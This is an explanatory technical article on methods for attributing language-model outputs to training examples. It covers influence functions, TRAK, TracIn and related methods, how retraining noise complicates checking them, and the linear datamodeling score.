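# Testing training data attribution in large language models by retraining

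## What an attribution score predicts

Training data attribution methods trace a machine learning model's behaviour back to its training examples. Each method scores every training example for how much it contributed to a chosen output. Engineers use these scores to look for mislabelled or harmful examples. Safety researchers hope to use them to tell whether a language model composed an alarming answer or largely copied it.

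In principle, anyone can check an attribution score by training a model without the example it scores. If that example mattered a great deal to an output, the new model should give a noticeably different output. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) make this the standard for the whole field, holding that an attribution method is useful insofar as it predicts what would happen after training on a different subset of the data. But retraining takes a lot of compute, which is why researchers use scores in its place and also why the scores are hard to check.

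### Losses, gradients and stages of training

A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on a document is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of documents and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

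Pretraining runs this procedure over a very large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set that developers pick for a particular purpose. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original parameters and trains only some small added matrices. Attribution studies often use LoRA because, as *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out, having few trainable parameters makes the curvature calculations described below feasible.

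### The leave-one-out effect

Attribution starts from a query, the prompt and response whose training sources someone wants to find. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses queries such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the answer "USA". The measured output, written $f$, is a single number that summarises the model's behaviour on the query. Most work uses the loss on the response. Park and colleagues prefer the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the training loss then takes the form of an ordinary logistic regression, for which statisticians already have good attribution formulas.

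Counterfactual retraining means training again on a changed dataset and seeing how the measured output changes. Its simplest case deletes one example. Let $D$ be the training set, $z_m$ one example in it, and $\theta^*(D)$ the parameters that result from training on $D$. The leave-one-out effect of $z_m$ is

$$f(\theta^*(D \setminus z_m)) - f(\theta^*(D)).$$

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, so applying the definition in practice requires averaging over runs or fixing the source of randomness. The more obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. Chang and colleagues pretrained their models on a corpus of 365 million examples, and scoring every example by this definition would take 365 million more pretraining runs.

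### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning. They use calculus to compute the effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight, rather than of deleting it, so they require no retraining.

Write the average training loss over $N$ examples as $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Now give one example a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the minimiser move:

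$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives back the original model, $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it. At a minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the training loss curves around the minimum. Solving for the derivative:

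$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a movement of the measured output, and multiplying by $-1/N$ converts "a little more weight" into "removed":

$$f(\theta^*(D \setminus z_m)) - f(\theta^*(D)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

That is the influence function. Many papers drop the factor $1/N$, which is the same for every example and leaves the ranking alone.

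The formula is a dot product of two gradients, one for the query and one for the training example, with $H^{-1}$ in between. $H^{-1}$ shrinks directions in which the training loss curves steeply and stretches directions in which it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points, because a push in a direction that those points hardly constrain moves the model further. In their example, a classifier separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image with the test image's label counts as helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a non-negative dot product. With $H^{-1}$, many of those images count as harmful.

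Sign conventions differ between papers, which causes confusion. Koh and Liang, like Li and colleagues, report the derivative for adding weight, so a helpful example gets a negative score when the measured output is the query's loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips the sign, so a positive score means that the model would lose confidence in its prediction if the example were removed. The formula above also uses the sign for removal, so for a query's loss, a positive score means that deleting the example would raise the loss and the example therefore helped. A positive score can be read as helpful in most of the other methods too. If the measured output is the log-odds, where higher is better, the formula above gives helpful examples negative scores and needs a minus sign to restore that reading.

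### What the derivation requires, and damping

The second step requires training to have reached a minimum $\theta^*$, where the gradient is zero, and the third requires the Hessian $H$ to have an inverse. Koh and Liang meet both conditions by assuming a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction.

Large language models satisfy neither requirement. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. A network with many parameters also usually has directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. The curvature along such a direction is zero, so inverting $H$ would mean dividing by zero. Away from a minimum, some curvatures can also be negative.

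The standard fix is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, so that the formula divides by $\sigma + \lambda$ instead of the curvature $\sigma$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the damped Hessian is invertible and nearly flat directions no longer dominate the score. Researchers often also replace the Hessian with the closely related Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvatures when the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as the usual language-modelling loss is.

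*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping amounts to adding a penalty on the distance from the already trained parameters. A damped influence function therefore estimates what would happen if the model adjusted to the loss of the deleted data while staying near its trained parameters, rather than if it were retrained from scratch. The estimates still agree well with leave-one-out retraining for linear models, but often don't for neural networks.

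### An example by hand

The formula is an approximation even when every assumption holds, and an example with three data points is enough to show why. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on an example $z$ is $(z - \theta)^2$. The mean, 4, minimises the average loss. Retraining without the 9 gives the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, so the leave-one-out effect on $\theta$ is exactly −2.5.

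For the influence function, take $\theta$ itself as the measured output, so that $\nabla f = 1$. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is $2(4 - 9) = -10$. The second derivative of the average loss is 2. The prediction is

$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot (-10) = -1.67.$$

The direction is right and the size is a third too small, although the loss is convex, the minimum exact and the Hessian trivially invertible. To find the missing 0.83, let the 9 have a weight $w$ that slides from 1 (present) to 0 (gone). The estimate is then a weighted mean,

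$$\theta(w) = \frac{1 + 2 + 9w}{2 + w}, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dw} = \frac{15}{(2+w)^2}.$$

The slope is 1.67 at $w = 1$ and grows to 3.75 at $w = 0$, because reducing the weight on the 9 leaves less data to determine the estimate. The influence function extends the slope at $w = 1$ in a straight line to $w = 0$. The true path is curved, which accounts for the entire gap between the predicted and actual estimates.

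For a mean of $N$ numbers, the true effect of deleting one number is $N/(N-1)$ times the predicted effect. That factor is 1.5 here and almost exactly 1 with a million examples. Park and colleagues start from a logistic-regression formula whose denominator corrects for this error, but they omit the denominator from their own method because it made little difference. The error matters again when a whole group is deleted at once. First-order scores are additive, so the predicted effect of deleting a group is the sum of its members' scores. The predicted change is −1.67 for deleting the 9 and +0.67 for deleting the 2, which gives −1 for deleting both. The actual change is −3, from 4 to 1.

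Predicting the effect on a query adds a second linear approximation. Suppose the measured output is the squared loss on a query value of 3. That loss is 1 when $\theta = 4$ and 2.25 when $\theta = 1.5$, so deleting the 9 raises it by 1.25. The formula multiplies the slope of the query loss at 4, which is 2, by the estimated change in $\theta$, −1.67, and predicts a fall of 3.33, which would make the loss negative. Deleting the 9 actually moves $\theta$ past 3, where the loss starts to rise again, and the slope at 4 doesn't capture that rise. A dataset of three points is an extreme case, but the prediction has the wrong sign even though no assumption is violated.

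### Scoring methods

Even approximating $H^{-1}$ is difficult for a language model, because the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. Most methods in the literature differ mainly in how they get around this.

The crudest option, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and scores an example by the dot product or cosine of its gradient with the query's gradient. This would not change the ranking in the one-parameter example above, where the Hessian is a single positive number, but with many parameters the ranking can change considerably, as in the example with the 1s and 7s.

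TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, also uses plain dot products but has its own justification. One training step on $z_m$ changes the query's loss by about $-\eta\, \nabla L(z_m)^\top \nabla L(z_q)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a positive dot product means that the step lowered the query's loss. TracIn adds these contributions up over checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training:

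$$\text{TracIn}(z_m, z_q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_q, \theta_t).$$

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the change in the model over time, whereas a leave-one-out effect compares two training sets. The two can differ because an early step on one document might lower the query's loss by an amount that later documents would have supplied anyway. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that plain dot products also overrate outliers with unusually large gradients, which is a reason to prefer the cosine.

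LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang found fastest, uses the Hessian without forming the full matrix. It approximates the product $H^{-1}v$ for a gradient $v$ by repeating the update $r \leftarrow v + (I - \alpha(\tilde{H} + \lambda I))\,r$, where $\tilde{H}$ is an estimate of the curvature from a small random batch and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. As the updates repeat, $\alpha r$ approaches the damped product. Each update takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often require thousands of updates.

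EK-FAC avoids the repetition by simplifying the matrix. It treats the layers of the network as independent of one another. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature by a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. One of the small matrices comes from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each of the resulting directions, a step that plain K-FAC omits. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the Kronecker product replaces a matrix with a million rows with two matrices of about a thousand rows each. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the parameters in one type of layer.

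*DataInf* (2023) introduces another approximation of the influence function, suited to models fine-tuned with LoRA, and reports that it is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. The paper evaluates the method using proxies, such as whether training examples from the query's class score higher than examples from other classes. A method can pass that check even if all its predictions about retrained models are wrong.

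Several methods shrink the gradients before doing anything else. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which cuts billions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on these shortened gradients. With $\phi$ for the projected gradient of the log-odds, $\Phi$ for the matrix of all training examples' projected gradients, and $p_m$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on $z_m$, the score from a single model is

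$$\phi(z_q)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z_m)\,(1 - p_m).$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian, and the factor $1 - p_m$ lowers the score of examples the model already gets right with confidence. The full method combines several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. LoGra is a more efficient projection that makes influence functions practical for billion-parameter models. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) presents it as a way to credit or pay data providers.

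TrackStar is the method of Chang and colleagues, and they built it to search an entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. It scores an example by the cosine between two corrected gradients, where the correction is

$$g(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the optimiser's record of each gradient component's typical size, keeps a few very large components from dominating. $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 dimensions. The team estimated $R$, an approximation of the Hessian, partly from the training examples and partly from the queries. They included the queries because the top results otherwise tended to be texts worded like the question template. A TrackStar score is a cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, so it can rank documents but doesn't estimate how much the loss would change.

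All of these work from one or a few saved models. Another line of work follows the training run itself. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, begin with the effect of dropping an example at one training step and carry that effect forward through every later step, each of which partly erases it. Doing this exactly means storing every intermediate state of the model, and the largest network for which they knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, cuts training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Where an influence function divides by the curvature $\sigma$, SOURCE multiplies by

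$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

for a segment of $K$ steps. In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$. In flat directions it levels off at $\eta K$, because a finite number of steps can only carry the parameters so far. Damping with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ behaves in much the same way, which gives the damping constant a meaning that it otherwise lacks. SOURCE can also separate an example's effect in pretraining from what fine-tuning later did to it.

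*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It treats the whole training run, with its starting point and data order fixed, as one function from example weights to measured output, and differentiates through all of it. This removes the errors that come from approximating the Hessian or assuming convergence, but the prediction is still a first-order estimate. On the data 1, 2 and 9, the exact derivative of a fully trained estimate is the same 1.67, so the prediction for deleting the 9 still falls short of the actual change. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the example weights, and many standard procedures don't unless they are modified.

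The datamodels method instead retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the measured output from which examples were present. The regression coefficients are the attribution scores. Park and colleagues regard datamodels as a kind of oracle, accurate but possibly requiring tens of thousands of training runs.

Two more scores use no gradients. Representation similarity (RepSim) compares hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes while processing a text, and ranks a training example by how close its vector is to the query's. BM25, a formula from text search, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and uses no information from the model. Bae and colleagues observe that neither kind of score is connected to a counterfactual or can mark a document as harmful to the answer. However,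 both take little compute and are competitive on several of the tests researchers use.

### Resembling, stating and causing

A document can resemble a query, state its answer, or cause the model to give that answer. For the query about Carleton College, a sentence giving the country of another college resembles the query, while an encyclopedia entry that places Carleton in Minnesota effectively states the answer. The text alone doesn't show whether either document caused the model to answer "USA".

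Deleting a document that states a fact can have almost no effect on the model if a thousand other documents state it too. Together, those documents may still be the entire cause of the model's answer, so leaving out one example at a time can miss their combined effect. A document can also affect the answer without stating the fact. Chang and colleagues found that many top-ranked texts for factual queries never give the fact in full and seem instead to strengthen more general tendencies, such as which names are common or what type of answer follows a given type of question.

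BM25 measures how closely a document resembles the query. A human reader, or a classifier trained for the purpose, can check whether a passage states the answer. Influence functions and related methods estimate causation, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Under the Influence* that a high score may come from a feature the training example shares with the query that only correlates with the property of interest. Reading the top-ranked documents is a poor safeguard, since a document that resembles the query will look like a plausible cause whether or not it was one. Testing whether it was a cause requires changing the training set, retraining the model and comparing the measured outputs.

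## What counts as the true effect when training is random

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so the leave-one-out effect depends on which runs are compared. Evaluators have to decide which models an attribution score is supposed to compare before they can judge whether it is correct.

### Fixing the seed or averaging over seeds

Training from scratch starts from random parameters, called the initialisation. A random shuffle then determines which documents share a batch and the order of the batches. The initialisation and the shuffle both come from a random number generator, so fixing its seed (the number that starts it) fixes them both.

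Hardware adds some randomness that the seed doesn't control. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish, and over thousands of training steps these rounding differences can grow into a noticeably different model.

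Let $\xi$ stand for all the random choices in a run, the notation that Bae and colleagues use in the SOURCE paper. An experimenter can hold $\xi$ fixed and measure

$$f(\theta(D \setminus z_m, \xi)) - f(\theta(D, \xi)),$$

or average over many values of it and measure

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(\theta(D \setminus z_m, \xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(\theta(D, \xi))\big].$$

The averaged quantity is called the expected leave-one-out effect. It measures how the document affects a typical model that the training recipe produces. The fixed-seed quantity is the effect on one particular model, which is what a developer cares about when a deployed model has given a strange answer.

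Even with the same seed, software that shuffles 999 documents instead of 1,000 will generally produce a completely different order, so comparing the two runs mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of the reshuffle. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the original order and giving the removed document a weight of zero. The two runs will still diverge at the first batch that contained the document, and later steps can increase the difference. The removal did cause the final difference in that run, but another seed might give a difference of the opposite sign.

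### Steps, epochs and continued training

An experimenter who removes data must also choose how long to train. Suppose the original run makes three passes (epochs) over 1,000 documents in batches of 10, which takes 300 steps. If the experimenter removes half the documents, three epochs take only 150 steps, so the new model gets half as much training. Keeping the 300 steps means six epochs, so the model sees each remaining document twice as often. Either way, the change in the measured output reflects this difference in training as well as the missing documents. The distortion is tiny when only one document is removed, but the effect being measured is also tiny, so the distortion can still matter.

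Bae and colleagues keep the number of epochs fixed. This matters little in their main test, the linear datamodeling score, which compares models trained on subsets of equal size, so all the models lose the same number of training steps. It would matter more when comparing a model trained on a subset with one trained on the full dataset.

Some early studies, including Koh and Liang's, removed an example and continued training the existing model instead of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues warn that the measured change may come from the extra training steps rather than the removal, especially if the model had not converged.

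*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from these ambiguities that researchers should separate the target quantity from the approximation used to estimate it. The paper studies learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. Removing one record from such a learner's training can change everything that comes after it, so the experimenter has to decide whether the later data should change too.

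### How many runs one document needs

The number of training runs needed to estimate the average effect depends on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose removing a document raises the loss on the query by $\delta = 0.001$ on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.02$.

Train $n$ models with the document and $n$ without it, all with independent seeds. The average of $n$ independent runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the two averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ and a standard error of

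$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With one run in each arm, this is 0.028, or 28 times the effect. The measured difference would have the right sign about 51% of the time. To bring the standard error down to half the effect, set it equal to $\delta/2$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{8 \times 0.0004}{0.000001} = 3{,}200.$$

So the experiment takes 3,200 runs per arm, or 6,400 in total, for one document. The runs on the full dataset can be reused for every document, but each new document needs another 3,200 runs without it. With 3,200 runs per arm, the expected difference is only two standard errors from zero, so a conventional significance test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 6,300 runs per arm.

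Noise of this size also limits how well any attribution method can appear to perform. Suppose the true effects of different documents have a standard deviation of 0.001, and a method predicts every effect exactly. If the measurement error is 0.028, the correlation between the predictions and the measured effects would be about 0.04. If the error is 0.0005, as with 3,200 runs per arm, the correlation would be about 0.89. A low correlation with leave-one-out retraining can therefore mean either that the method is bad or that the experimenter trained too few models.

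### Measured noise in small image classifiers

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated the leave-one-out effect as a random variable with a mean and a variance over training runs. They measured how often the mean is large compared with the variation between runs.

They used very small datasets so that they could retrain without each example in turn. One had 150 images of handwritten digits from three classes, and the other had 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They tested on 900 and 500 images respectively, which made 135,000 and 250,000 pairs of a training image and a test image. For each training image, they trained with and without it from ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, giving 50 models with the image and 50 without it. They removed an image by setting its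 weight in the loss to zero. For each pair, they then used a t-test to compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant.

| Model | Training images | What varied between runs | Mean p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 150 digits | Initialisation | 0.331 |
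| Two-layer convolutional network | 150 digits | Batch order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 500 CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 500 CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 60,000 digits | Initialisation | 0.761 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | 150 digits | Batch order | 0.786 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | 500 CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.777 |

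In most settings the noise obscured the effect of the average training image. Initialisation contributed more noise than batch order, and the transformer gave far less stable effects than the small convolutional network. (The row for 60,000 digits uses a sample of 1,000 pairs.) The p-values are safer for comparing settings than as literal probabilities, because a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5 if removal had no effect, and several of these means are higher. The evidence on model size is also a little weaker than the paper suggests. The paper compares a three-layer network's score of 0.370 on the digits with the two-layer network's 0.025, but its appendix lists the three-layer runs as varying the initialisation, and the two-layer network scored 0.331 when initialisation varied.

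Nguyen and colleagues ran the same test on the attribution scores. Influence functions were about as unstable as the effects they are meant to predict. The cosine of the gradients was much steadier, with a mean p-value of 0.003 on the digits when the initialisation varied. The team regard this steadiness as overconfidence, since the true effects were not steady. In the digit experiment they present in detail, no method's average score correlated with the average leave-one-out effect.

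They did find some pairs whose effect was consistent across runs, but these were rare, and there were almost none for the transformer. They recommend using and testing attribution only on such pairs. But finding them requires the repeated retraining that attribution was meant to avoid.

### Attributing the distribution of outcomes

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) say that a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each training run draws one model from it. Removing a document changes the distribution. In their account, an attribution method should predict the new distribution rather than the outcome of a single run.

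Because training is random, influence can be defined in several ways. Let $X$ be the measured output of a model trained on the full data, and $Y$ that of a model trained without the document. Mean influence is $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$, the expected leave-one-out effect with the sign reversed. Variance influence is $\text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}(X)$, which is how much removing the document increases the output's variance across training runs. Wasserstein influence is how far probability must be moved to turn one output distribution into the other, so it reflects changes in the distribution's shape as well as its mean.

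A document's importance can depend heavily on how its effect is defined. In a small constructed regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs. A method that measures only changes in the average would miss the neighbour's effect on the spread.

To see how often the definitions disagree, the team retrained two small networks on 20 random subsets of the data, each with 10% removed, using 50 seeds per subset. One network predicted the strength of concrete from eight measurements and the other classified handwritten digits. They kept the number of training steps constant however much data they removed. The top tenth of subsets by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% for concrete and 54% for digits. For mean and variance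 influence, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, close to the 10% expected from two unrelated rankings. Some of that disagreement may be sampling error, because a variance estimated from 50 runs is uncertain by about 20%.

The same paper shows directly that averaging over seeds can make leave-one-out retraining usable as a test. For the concrete network, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted the effect of removing single data points by differentiating exactly through the training run. The correlation between these predictions and the results from individual retrained models was close to zero, but it rose steadily as results were averaged over more seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on matching the runs. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a sound test with a poor signal-to-noise ratio.

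This partly conflicts with the earlier study. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the poor correlations partly to a mismatch between retraining, which changes the whole course of training, and gradient-based scores, which describe a small local change to a finished model. Ten seeds were probably too few to settle the matter. But when they kept only the pairs with consistent effects, where noise should matter least, the correlations rose and were still weak. The concrete result also doesn't directly show that influence functions are accurate, since the method that reached 90% was exact differentiation, which takes far more computation. The two findings are compatible if noise hides the performance of good methods and the methods that take less computation also have errors.

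Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that exact differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat, if training is long enough, the learning rate shrinks suitably, and some further conditions hold. The proof does not require the loss to be convex. A user can then train several models, shift each one by its own influence function, and treat the results as approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without the document. The supporting experiments so far cover only small networks, none of them language models.

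### Ways around the noise

Averaging over seeds is the most direct remedy, but it requires a lot of computation. Bae and colleagues retrained between 5 and 100 times for each of 100 data subsets, or up to 10,000 models for a single task. Averaging also discards information about the particular model someone may want to explain.

Removing a group of documents makes the effect larger while the noise stays about the same. If each of ten documents has an effect of 0.001 and the effects add up, removing all ten changes the loss by 0.01. The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it falls from 3,200 per arm to 32. With a hundred such documents, one run per arm is enough. This is why most of the tests in later sections remove groups. Bae and colleagues found that agreement with retraining dropped sharply when they removed only one example. However, removing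 a group doesn't show the effect of each document, so a method could predict the group's effect correctly while misjudging many of its members. The effects of documents removed together also need not add up.

Fixing all the randomness in training reduces the noise itself. If the two arms use matched seeds and their outputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs of runs needed falls to $8\sigma^2(1-\rho)/\delta^2$. A correlation of 0.9 would cut 3,200 pairs to 320. In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the randomness, which leaves a single true answer to predict. That answer applies to only one seed, though, and a document that helps under one data order may do nothing under another. It is common to fix only some of the randomness. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, start the two models they compare from the same initialisation but order the training data independently. This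 removes the noise from initialisation, which Nguyen and colleagues found to be the larger source.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, and starting every run from the same pretrained model removes most of the variation from initialisation. Bae and colleagues, for instance, fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in their language-modelling test. Researchers can also control exactly what the model learns. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the training data consist of invented facts that the pretrained model could not have known. The experimenter chooses how many documents state each fact and whether to add distractors that share its wording, then trains one model per seed for each configuration.

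Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a clear signal, however. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained transformer had the highest p-values, even though it was fine-tuned from a fixed initialisation. One image among 150 may have very little effect on a model that has already learned a great deal about images. And a method that correctly traces a few thousand fine-tuning documents may still fail on a pretraining corpus, where the relevant text may be spread over many documents used long before training ended.

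### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

The remaining option is to retrain a small model and assume that the large one would respond in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models ranging from 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six of these sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and data-selection algorithms picked the other four. For each of six test datasets, they then correlated the small models' losses with the largest model's losses across the ten training sets.

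The small models' losses generally correlated strongly with the large model's, and more strongly the closer the models were in size. The correlation was still strong for models of 57 million parameters, which took 1/175 as much computation to train as the large model. The 40-million-parameter models, which took 1/370 as much, tracked the large model closely on four of the six test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the small models' losses correlated highly with the large model's even though the small models did no better than guessing.

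Agreement varied more across individual test items. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, the small and large models' losses moved together for the great majority of items. On SQuAD, the relationship was weaker for many items. This is a concern for attribution because it usually starts from a single query, often a factual one.

These results concern whole corpora. Swapping Wikipedia for another source changes a model's loss much more than removing one document does, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether small and large models agree on which documents matter. It also used only ten training sets. Even an observed correlation of 0.9 from ten independent points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98.

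Khaddaj and colleagues did test attribution scores for individual examples, but on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on small networks and used them to predict how the largest network would respond to training on random subsets. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.21 when the scores came from the largest network, and it never fell below 0.19, even for networks 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' scores were almost as predictive as the largest network's, but all the correlations were low, which the team attribute partly to the weakness of current attribution methods and partly to randomness in retraining.

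If the agreement does extend to documents in language models, averaging would take much less computation with small models. With 175 times less computation per run, the 3,200 runs per arm in the invented example would take about as much computation as 18 runs of the 760-million-parameter model. But a smaller model may have a different effect size and a different amount of noise, so the required number of runs would have to be recalculated.

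## The linear datamodeling score

Removing many documents at once can change a model's outputs by more than the random variation between retraining runs. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this to grade attribution methods. An evaluator retrains the model on random subsets of the data and checks how well a method's attribution scores predict which subsets lead to higher outputs. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs, so a method that orders the subsets perfectly gets 1 and random scores get about 0.

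### From datamodels to the LDS

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS together with TRAK in 2023. They adapted it from datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues had published the year before. For $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and the measured outputs $f$ of the models trained on them, a datamodel's scores $\beta$ solve the regression

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(\theta^*(S_j))\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

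The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ has a 1 for every example in the subset and a 0 for every other, so $\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is the sum of the included examples' scores. The last term penalises large scores and pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the fit stable when there are more examples than trained models.

Fitting a datamodel means finding the scores that best predict the outputs of retrained models. The LDS measures how well scores from another method predict those outputs. This takes far fewer retrained models than fitting a datamodel. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, because the average over many queries stabilizes quickly.

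They preferred the LDS to several older tests. Judging the scores by reading the top-ranked examples is subjective. Comparing scores with leave-one-out effects requires too much retraining for a large model. Results on a practical task, such as finding mislabelled examples, may depend on the details of the task.

The LDS can tell apart methods that leave-one-out tests cannot, as shown by a benchmark of nine methods that Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran in *dattri*, a software library for attribution. On linear models, all nine methods beat random scores on both tests. On neural networks, no method did noticeably better than random at predicting leave-one-out effects, but under the LDS, TRAK did much better than random, five methods did somewhat better, and three did no better.

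### The procedure

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the documents.
2. Train $R$ models on each subset with different seeds, and average their measured outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the documents in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, across the $M$ subsets.
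5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every query and average the correlations.

In the notation of Bae and colleagues, with $\tau(z_q, z)$ for the score of document $z$ on query $z_q$, the LDS for one query is

$$\rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}_\xi[f(z_q, \theta(S_j, \xi))]\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z_q, z)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where the average over $R$ runs estimates the expectation over the random choices $\xi$.

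The same $M \times R$ models can be used for every query and every attribution method, whereas leave-one-out testing needs new models for each document it removes. The subsets are usually half the size of the training set. If effects add up, this size maximizes the variance of the true output across random subsets, which is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the real differences between subsets are only 60% as large as with $\alpha = 0.5$, while the noise from retraining stays about the same.

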